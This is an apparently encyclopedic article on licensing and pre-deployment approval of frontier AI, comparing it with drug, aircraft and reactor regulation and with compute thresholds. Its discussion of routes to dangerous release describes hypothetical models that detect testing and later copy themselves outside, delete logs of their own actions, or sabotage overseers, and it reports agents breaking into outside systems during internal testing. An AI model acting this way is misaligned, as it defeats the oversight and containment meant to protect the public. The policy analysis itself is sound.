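# Licensing and pre-deployment approval of frontier AI models

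## What licensing and approval mean, and how a dangerous model gets released

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid companies to build or release the most capable AI models without a government's permission. Governments already control medicines, passenger aircraft and nuclear reactors in this way. A country could require either or both of two kinds of permission. A *developer licence* allows a company to train or release such models at all, subject to conditions, and the government can withdraw it. A *model approval* allows the release of one particular model after officials have reviewed the evidence about it.

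As of June 2026, the United States required neither licensing nor pre-deployment approval for frontier AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal scheme in which companies may voluntarily show the government their models before release. Proposals for a compulsory scheme date back to 2017.

### Frontier models and the stages of their life

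The models at issue are *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at least about as capable as the best that exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, adds to this definition that the model *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because many of the paper's proposed rules would have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the definition is too loose to write into law.

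Some of the danger comes from misuse, such as a person using a model to attack a computer network. Another danger is *misalignment*, where the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the worry that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals and then seek power to achieve them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines an argument with the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy". A misaligned model like this can make the release decision difficult because it is useful and seems to behave well, so the people deciding would like to release it.

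A model goes through several stages, and release is only one of them. During *training*, developers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. The result is in effect a single computer file, which a thief can copy before the model has any users. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving AI models, treats this risk as a reason to regulate early. In *internal deployment*, the company's own staff use the model, including for further AI research. A *limited release* gives access to selected outsiders, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Full *external deployment* opens the model to customers or the public. If the company publishes the parameters, the model is *open-weight*, and nobody can recall it.

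After a model is approved, developers can change what it is able to do by retraining it on new data, connecting it to search engines and other software, or finding better ways of prompting it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives an example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of a hearing in May 2023. A month after releasing its GPT-4 model, OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT, and outsiders soon built a program called Auto-GPT that could use the internet and write code with little supervision. An approval based on tests of GPT-4 alone would have covered a rather different system from the ones people were soon using.

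The stages also overlap. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the parameters on several websites within a week.

### How permission differs from milder rules

Debates about AI often run licensing together with weaker instruments. The table gives one example of each, several of them from outside AI.

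| Instrument | What it involves | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | A company needs permission to carry on the activity | A bank in the European Union needs a licence to operate, and supervisors can revoke it | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Model approval | A regulator reviews one product before sale | The US aviation regulator certifies a new aircraft design after ground and flight tests | *Certified Safe* |
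| Registration | A company or person joins a government list | Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens in the United States must register | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Notification | A company tells the government about an event | New York's RAISE Act gives AI developers 72 hours to report an incident | CSIS |
| Voluntary testing | A company lets officials examine a model if it wishes | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to tests by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models | CSIS |
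| Disclosure rule | A company publishes information | California's S.B. 53 makes developers publish a safety framework | CSIS |
| Liability | An injured person sues | The buyer of a faulty ladder takes its maker to court | Senate Judiciary Committee |

Only licensing or approval lets an official keep a model off the market. The other instruments leave the release decision to the company, though they may make a reckless release more expensive or embarrassing.

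Lawyers and political scientists call the stricter kind of rule *approval regulation*, under which nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has reviewed the results of required tests and approved it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) extends the term to permission to develop and produce a product, as well as to market it, and takes the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as its models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), written with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind, defines the term more carefully. Under its definition, a regulator must make the firm run tests and use the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. If the regulator has no veto, the firm only has a duty to report. For example, a US executive order of 2023 told developers of powerful models to send certain test results to the government, but did not require them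 to get approval.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the regulator's power to direct testing and its power to veto a release strengthen each other. A firm follows the regulator's instructions on how to test because it cannot sell without the results. It also tests more than it would by choice, since the regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm does. Most of the cost of such a regime therefore comes from the experiments before the decision.

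Revoking a developer's licence halts all of its frontier work, which makes revocation a frightening threat but an awkward one to carry out. Refusing to approve a model holds back only that model.

### Three routes to a dangerous release

If a company releases a dangerously misaligned model, either nobody had found the danger, or someone had evidence of it but gave that evidence too little weight, or someone recognised the danger and released the model anyway.

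*Undetected risk* is danger that nobody found before release. For example, a company might run its full set of tests on a model that can tell when it is being tested, and see it behave well throughout. Six months later, while working unsupervised in a customer's network, the model could copy itself to an outside server. As Anderljung and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers have long known that models can behave differently in testing and in use, and a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Users have kept finding new abilities and faults in models long after release.

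In cases of *discounted risk*, the decision-maker has evidence of the risk but explains it away or gives it too little weight. For example, a model might twice delete the logs of its own actions during testing, and the team might blame a fault in the test software. The model could then launch on schedule and later do the same thing in a hospital's records system. Time pressure makes the harmless explanation more tempting. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

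*Accepted risk* is a risk that the decision-maker recognised and chose to take. For example, a company's safety staff might estimate in the release memo that a new model has a one-in-fifty chance of sabotaging the people overseeing it. The chief executive reads the memo but approves the release, believing that a rival will ship something worse within weeks.

Releasing a powerful model always involves accepting some risk, so it matters how much risk the company accepts and who can see the limit it sets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that after training GPT-4 his company spent more than six months looking for harms and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI therefore both ran the tests and set the standards for passing them. Standards also differ between companies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists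 as an unsolved problem how to make developers' criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare. European Union guidance does at least require a developer to give its reasons for proceeding.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a decision-maker discounted a risk or accepted it, because that depends on what the decision-maker believed at the time. A written record would help. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want companies to record, before each important decision, who challenged it, what they said and who decided.

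Some models do harm without going through any release review. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in 2026, AI agents under internal testing at OpenAI broke into outside systems after engineers missed the significance of early signs. A model can also be stolen before release. A licence that covered only external deployment would not apply in either case.

### The same evidence before a different judge

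Under licensing, a government decides whether to accept the risk of releasing a model, instead of the company that developed it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can currently question, warn or publicly criticise most AI laboratories, but cannot stop a release. A licensing authority could, but its evidence would come largely from the developer, or from tests much like the developer's own. The central question about licensing is therefore what changes when a different body decides on similar evidence.

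Requiring approval may raise the safety standard for release, because a company does not bear all the harm it risks. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it would still expect to profit. An official who counted all of the damage would refuse approval unless users gained more than $3 billion. *Certified Safe* makes the general point that the risks fall on whole populations while developers collect most of the rewards.

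An official with no launch date to meet might also read the evidence differently and take the deleted logs seriously. A danger that left no trace in anyone's data would be harder for either the regulator or the company to catch.

The government won't necessarily be more cautious than the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and tax revenue. An official who wants a national champion to stay ahead could approve a model that the company's own staff had doubts about.

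### Where the proposal came from

The comparison with drugs predates ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017), a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed requiring companies to get approval from a new federal agency before selling certain complex algorithms. The maker would have to show that the product was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. The agency could also use less strict tools, such as setting standards or requiring disclosure, and would leave most algorithms unregulated.

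Tutt thought that lawsuits would come too late. Courts would struggle to say what counts as negligence by an algorithm, to trace a harm back to a flaw in it, and to divide the blame among those who wrote, trained and used it. Because grievous errors would be rare, courts would also have few cases to learn from before the damage was done. He drew on the history of the FDA, which in 1938 gained the power to review drugs before they were sold, after an untested medicine had killed more than a hundred people. He urged Congress to act before algorithms caused an equivalent disaster.

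His examples show how much narrower the problem looked then. A self-driving car might have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A general-purpose model has no single job to which such a figure could apply.

Others took up the comparison with the FDA over the following years, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studied the idea. The comparison reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman and Marcus appeared before a Senate subcommittee. Altman asked for a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to have the power to revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. His plan combined a developer licence with a form of model approval. Marcus emphasised approval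 and proposed a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, in which the company would have to persuade qualified outsiders that the benefits exceeded the harms. He also wanted the agency to keep monitoring products after release and to be able to recall them.

Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of a licence, pointing out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency. She argued that existing regulators should enforce rules on particular high-risk uses of AI, and said only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Altman himself said that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, included licensing in a legislative framework.

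Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early argument for licensing, also in 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly through copying, theft or publication. Because fines come after the fact, they suggested requiring companies to hold a licence to deploy a model widely and to meet safety standards to keep it.

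They doubted that licensing deployment would be enough, and argued for licensing development as well. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before release. Companies also use models internally and give hired testers access well before the official launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might never release a model, and instead use it to create inventions to sell. Oversight of development would also let regulators see what was coming. As conditions of the licence, they proposed security against theft, registers of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They had precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need even for test flights.

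The paper argued that licensing would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could be excessive. It also warned that rules could be fixed too early or burden small firms, and that regulators might lack the expertise to resist the industry. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, opposed the idea, calling it a recipe for "technological stagnation". The institute's concern was instead that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and distract from enforcing existing law.

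Three years later, the models were far more capable, and American legislators had mostly chosen lighter regulation. CSIS found that by June 2026 the most demanding state bills had failed, while laws that largely codified what the big developers already did had passed.

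## How drugs, aircraft and reactors are approved

Most of the precedents for licensing AI come from three American agencies, which rely on different kinds of proof. The FDA approves medicines based mainly on trials in people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft based on engineering analysis backed by tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors based on compliance with detailed rules that have wide safety margins built in.

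### Drugs

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first apply to the FDA. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, lists the application's contents: results from animal studies, manufacturing information, plans for the trials and data from any earlier human research. An FDA team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a chemist then has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments on how to improve the study.

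The trials run in three phases, and more people take the drug as evidence about it builds up. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefit and further side effects | About 33% |
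| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and gather most of the safety data | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then files a marketing application, for which the FDA expects adequate data from two large, controlled trials. The legal standard is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning well-controlled studies from which experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The law also allows the agency to accept one such study with confirmatory evidence. The FDA needs proof of benefit to judge safety because it weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. Doctors and patients accept side effects from a cancer drug, for example, that they would not accept from a headache pill.

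Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug, and the law gives the agency 180 days to decide. In practice, the FDA now takes 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide on most new molecules within ten months, or six for priority cases.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of a trial's 3,000 participants will have it. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It collects reports of side effects, inspects factories, orders label changes, requires further studies and can take a drug off the market.

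Companies are slow to finish those further studies. Five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. An earlier draft of their analysis, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), adds that for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments were late by the end of 2020. A company with other drugs in development has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, but that evidently does not get the studies done on time. The FDA has the most influence while the company is waiting for permission to sell.

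### Aircraft

An airliner needs three certificates. A *type certificate* approves the design, a *production certificate* approves the manufacturer's system for building copies, and an *airworthiness certificate* allows an individual aircraft to fly.

The type certificate takes the most work. The FAA and the manufacturer first settle the *certification basis*, the list of requirements the design must meet. They then agree on how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each one, by flight test, laboratory test or calculation. The manufacturer carries out the plan, and the FAA checks the results against the list. *Certified Safe* bases its scheme for AI mainly on this process, partly because both sides know in advance what will count as proof.

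For systems such as flight controls and electrics, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how to show that a design is safe. The more harm a failure would do, the less likely it has to be:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
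| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

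No test programme could confirm such a number directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it by drawing a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and multiplying the probabilities. If the main part fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, the two together cause a disaster once in a billion hours.

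Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If the main part and the backup sit in the same compartment, one fire can destroy both. Applicants therefore have to look for shared causes of failure, including fires, bird strikes, maintenance errors and design mistakes.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. Designers are told to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable, and the failure must not be catastrophic. The FAA can still reject a design that meets the one-in-a-billion figure if experience shows that the failure happens. It also considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics, and has specialists judge whether people could cope.

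Engineers can test a simple aircraft system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one, which may have too many possible states to identify or test. The manufacturer may then use *development assurance*, which means controlling how the system is made. The manufacturer writes down every requirement, checks that the list is complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets it. This work has to be more rigorous when a failure could have worse consequences.

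*Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. A mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to the low death count before the collision, so it does not show how much certification achieved. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed abroad.

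### Reactors

A company can get permission for a nuclear power plant in two steps, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or it can apply for a *combined licence*, which covers both but still requires inspections and tests before the plant starts up. Once a plant is running, the NRC stations resident inspectors there.

The legal standard for reactors is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which Congress left undefined in 1954. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains how officials gave it a practical meaning. In the early years they could not calculate the probability of an accident, so they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several layers of protection. The NRC still presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it complies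 with the rules, but can demand more when it learns of a new hazard.

A major study introduced *probabilistic risk assessment* in 1975. Analysts estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core, how often radioactive material would then escape from the plant, and how many people it would harm. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's independent advisory committee pressed for numerical safety goals, and the commission adopted a set in 1986.

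The main goals are that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death, and that the plant's operation adds no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an online explainer, puts the ordinary American risks at about 50 accidental deaths and 200 cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year. At those rates, the limits are about one accidental death a year per 2 million nearby residents and one cancer death a year per 500,000.

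Engineers find it easier to work with the frequencies of events inside the plant. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is less than one event per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, which for 100 reactors would mean less than one a century. Its guideline for a large release of radioactive material is less than one per million years of a reactor's operation. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives a widely used benchmark of one per 100,000 years for a large *early* release.

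NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release". In 1993 they concluded that if the chance of such a release had to stay below one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commission let them stop. The goals also leave out contaminated land, although the Chernobyl accident had shown how much it matters.

The commission uses the goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. It does not make any of these numbers a condition of a licence, because it decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain for that. Its advisers warned of poor data, gaps in the physics and the "inevitable incompleteness" of any analysis.

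The licensing process is changing quickly because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to speed it up. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the rules. In October 2026 the commission set a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest, without changing the standards applicants must meet (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

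### A product that stays the same

The FDA approves a particular molecule. A tablet made ten years later contains the same molecule, so the trial results still apply to it and the agency can pool reports from thousands of patients.

Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of such a fixed product as one of the main reasons frontier AI fits approval badly. It is unclear when a model should count as a new product after someone has connected it to other software or fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data). According to Carpenter's draft, too broad a definition would spread officials' attention over so many models that they miss dangers, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous models escape review.

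Aircraft certification is the best fit here because airliners, like AI models, change after approval. The FAA decides case by case how much new evidence a modification needs. Sometimes a short statement that the old safety assessment still holds is enough, but other modifications require a new plan. An AI regulator could likewise ask for little evidence when a developer changes a chatbot's tone, and much more when the developer lets the model run code unsupervised.

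The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

Both approaches depend on knowing what a change will affect. An engineer can trace which systems a new pump affects, but nobody can yet reliably tell what fine-tuning an AI model will affect. A company that wants to modify another manufacturer's aircraft may also have to produce the safety assessment for the affected parts itself if the manufacturer will not share its data. A business that adapts someone else's AI model would often be in this position, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that it would have the expertise or inside information to test as rigorously as the developer.

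### Tests that predict behaviour in use

Of the three systems, drug approval is the most useful guide to testing AI models, because a trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands why, and developers don't fully understand how their models produce their behaviour. A regulator could copy the phases of drug trials by letting a developer release a model to a few hundred closely monitored users, then to several thousand, and then to the public.

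The comparison with drugs is limited because a model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect when it is being tested. The statistics are also less reassuring for models. A trial of 3,000 patients provides close to 3,000 separate observations because each patient's body is different. But 3,000 copies of a model share the same flaws, and a situation that never arose in the trial could trigger those flaws in every copy at once.

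In some areas of medicine, Carpenter and Ezell note, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on *surrogate endpoints*, which are indirect measures of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life. An AI evaluation is also a surrogate, because it measures performance on a test, while officials care about what the model will do in the world. Doctors can follow patients for years to find out whether smaller tumours mean longer lives, and they still argue about it. Nobody has comparable follow-up data linking test scores to AI catastrophes.

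The FAA uses development assurance for systems too complex to test fully. Engineers must write down what a system has to do and then show that the design does it. This approach seems hard to apply to AI models, because developers train a model's behaviour into it rather than specifying it line by line. Carpenter and Ezell mention interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, as a possible complement to behavioural tests, but leave open how much it can reveal about large models.

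### Known ways to fail

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to detect liver damage, count the cases and estimate their consequences.

Carpenter's draft uses a simple model from insurance to show what this knowledge makes possible. Total harm over a period *t* is the sum of the harms from each bad event:

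X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events and each Y is the cost of one event. If events happen at an average rate λ, the expected harm over time t is λ × t × the average cost per event. Suppose a drug injures the livers of 100 patients a year and each injury costs $200,000. The expected harm is then $20 million a year, which officials can compare with the drug's benefits.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often a misaligned AI model would cause harm or how severe the harm would be. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two degrees of ignorance. In the first, called *Knightian uncertainty*, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. In the second, some of the events are so new that nobody has thought to list them. The second is worse for a regulator, because adding up the risks requires a list of separate events. The British officials could divide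 their safety target by 100 because they thought they knew roughly how many ways an aircraft could fail catastrophically.

Reactor licensing is the closest match here, because early nuclear regulators also had to plan for disasters that had never happened. They relied on imagined accidents, pessimistic assumptions and layers of protection. Carpenter recommends that AI regulators begin in a similar way, by imagining accidents, which he calls "speculative pathology". People, perhaps helped by AI models, would describe in detail what could go wrong and how badly. He adds that officials should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined a world-ending disaster.

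Regulators can also fail to imagine important scenarios. Carpenter and Ezell point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Nuclear engineers knew the physics of the reactor and could work out which failures would overheat the core. A list of scenarios for AI would rest on much less theory, so a regulator would have less reason to trust that it was nearly complete.

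### Harm that stays contained

A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, but officials can collect the doses not yet taken. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the poisonous medicine that prompted the 1938 law, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. Similarly, the FAA can ground every aircraft of one type. These powers limit the harm from a wrong approval, though only for people not yet hurt.

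AI risks can spread to people who never used the product, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Refusing approval may not remove the danger either, since thieves could still take a rejected model, whereas a rejected drug is harmless in storage. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval before starting a large training run or operating a large data centre.

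Reactor regulation comes closest to what proponents of AI licensing have in mind. The NRC protects neighbours as well as customers, and a company needs its permission before building a reactor. The NRC also plans for safeguards to fail. Its advisers proposed that if a core is damaged, the chance of a large release should be less than one in ten. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer how likely a model is to escape the company's control if it is misaligned. Unlike a reactor, however, a misaligned model may look for ways past the barriers around it, so those barriers may become less effective as the model becomes more capable.

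Contagious risks also make other countries' rules more important. If a foreign regulator approves a bad drug, the victims are mostly that country's citizens, but a model released abroad can do harm anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell worry that strict rules could drive AI laboratories to lenient countries. They also give a more hopeful precedent from drug approval, where Europe's rules were long weaker than those of the United States but eventually moved towards the American standard.

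### Companies that the regulator can see

Approval also depends on regulators knowing who is developing what, and whether they ran the required tests. Few companies can afford to develop a drug. They register it before human trials, and hospitals, statisticians and funders all see parts of the work. Insurers help enforce approval because they generally won't pay for an unapproved product.

Reactors are the closest match for frontier AI because both are very hard to build in secret. Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large data centre, so the companies that supply computing power could notice an unreported project. *Certified Safe* cites the small number of such models as a point in favour of approval, along with a fairly standard development process that has natural points for review. Unreported projects would be harder to notice if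 better methods made dangerous models cheap to train.

A regulator can more easily find out that a model exists than what its developer knows about it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators track hundreds of indicators every quarter. When they wrote in 2024, AI developers disclosed information inconsistently and might not have documented some of their internal tests. A regulator could therefore approve a model without knowing about an unfavourable result.

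### Whether the fit could improve

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approval of AI. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development. The second, perhaps more important, is that approval has worked where samples were large and risks were well defined, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophe. They stress that they have not shown approval to be impossible.

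Their main reason for hope is that the requirements for drug approval were added over time. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on the market. Approval for safety became a requirement in 1938, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. In the meantime, scientists worked out how to run clinical trials and measure toxicity, partly in response to regulators' demands.

AI regulation could develop in the same way. Governments could start by requiring developers to register their models and report incidents, then use what they learn to decide what an approval test should measure. Carpenter suggests that even a basic register would help show how often companies develop models without authorisation, since the cases discovered would give a minimum count. Meanwhile, researchers could standardise their evaluations so that results from different laboratories can be compared.

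Carpenter and Ezell recognise that this plan has a weakness, because the worst AI risks might cause harm that is hard to recover from. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 each followed a disaster that was terrible but limited, and lawmakers could then correct their mistake. If the first serious AI failure could be much larger, a government would have to require approval while the tests were still poor, and compensate for the poor tests with wider safety margins, as the early nuclear regulators did.

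## Which developers and models would need permission

Unlike drug law, which requires approval for every new medicine, an AI licensing law would exempt most models. It therefore needs a *trigger*, a fact about a model or its developer that makes the law apply. Legislators could base the trigger on the computation used in training, the size of the developer, the model's measured abilities, or an official's decision to designate the model.

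### Training compute

Most existing rules determine which models they cover by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Recent American state laws use 10²⁶, ten times as many. Developers of models above the EU threshold have duties such as testing and incident reporting. A licensing law could use a similar threshold to decide who must apply.

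The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard estimate for large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the estimate then counts only those active parameters. Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

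6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

This model's training compute is six times the EU threshold but below 10²⁶ operations. The developer can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish the training in about 70 days if they ran at half that speed.

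Compute is popular with regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also tracks cost, so small companies rarely reach the threshold. The estimates are rough, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission, found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.17 × 10²⁶. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

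A more serious problem is that compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Most of it used to go into *pretraining*, in which a model learns by predicting text in a huge collection. Later training took very little, and Erben and colleagues put one such step at about 1% of the total for Meta's Llama 3. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, they cite a figure of about 20%, and the extra training improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute it used. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's small o3-mini model, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months, though its training probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

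*Distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that it can save up to about nine-tenths of the training compute. With the maximum saving, a developer could match the example model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

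Developers can also use more computation when the model runs, letting it work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer usually lets a developer cut training computation about a hundredfold. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds it reviewed counts run-time computation.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But leading developers keep spending more, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be over 10²⁵ and none was known to be over 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models over 10²⁵ and 81 over 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore burden many ordinary models while missing a dangerous one that was trained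 efficiently.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, a developer would need to know what its rivals had trained to be sure where the threshold was. A dangerous model would also stop being covered once bigger ones appeared, even if nobody had learned to defend against it.

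*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute works best as a cheap first filter for finding developers that may need closer attention. That seems right for licensing too. Developers above a low compute threshold could be required to contact the regulator, which could then use other evidence to decide who needs permission.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their example threshold covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Company spending changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for officials to track.

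Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers aren't tied to any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a spy might steal a powerful algorithm. A company might run dozens of small models together, none of which crosses a compute threshold. It might also use a misaligned model to train its successors or monitor its security. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

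These arguments support licensing developers more than approving individual models, since a billion-dollar company also makes many harmless models. A spending trigger would miss a small company that cheaply distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, and a revenue trigger would miss a developer that built a frontier model with investors' money before selling anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft congressional bill that combines 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $50 million, so it would not cover a well-funded company with no sales. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan and considers general thresholds based on the developer undesirable for now.

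### Measured capability

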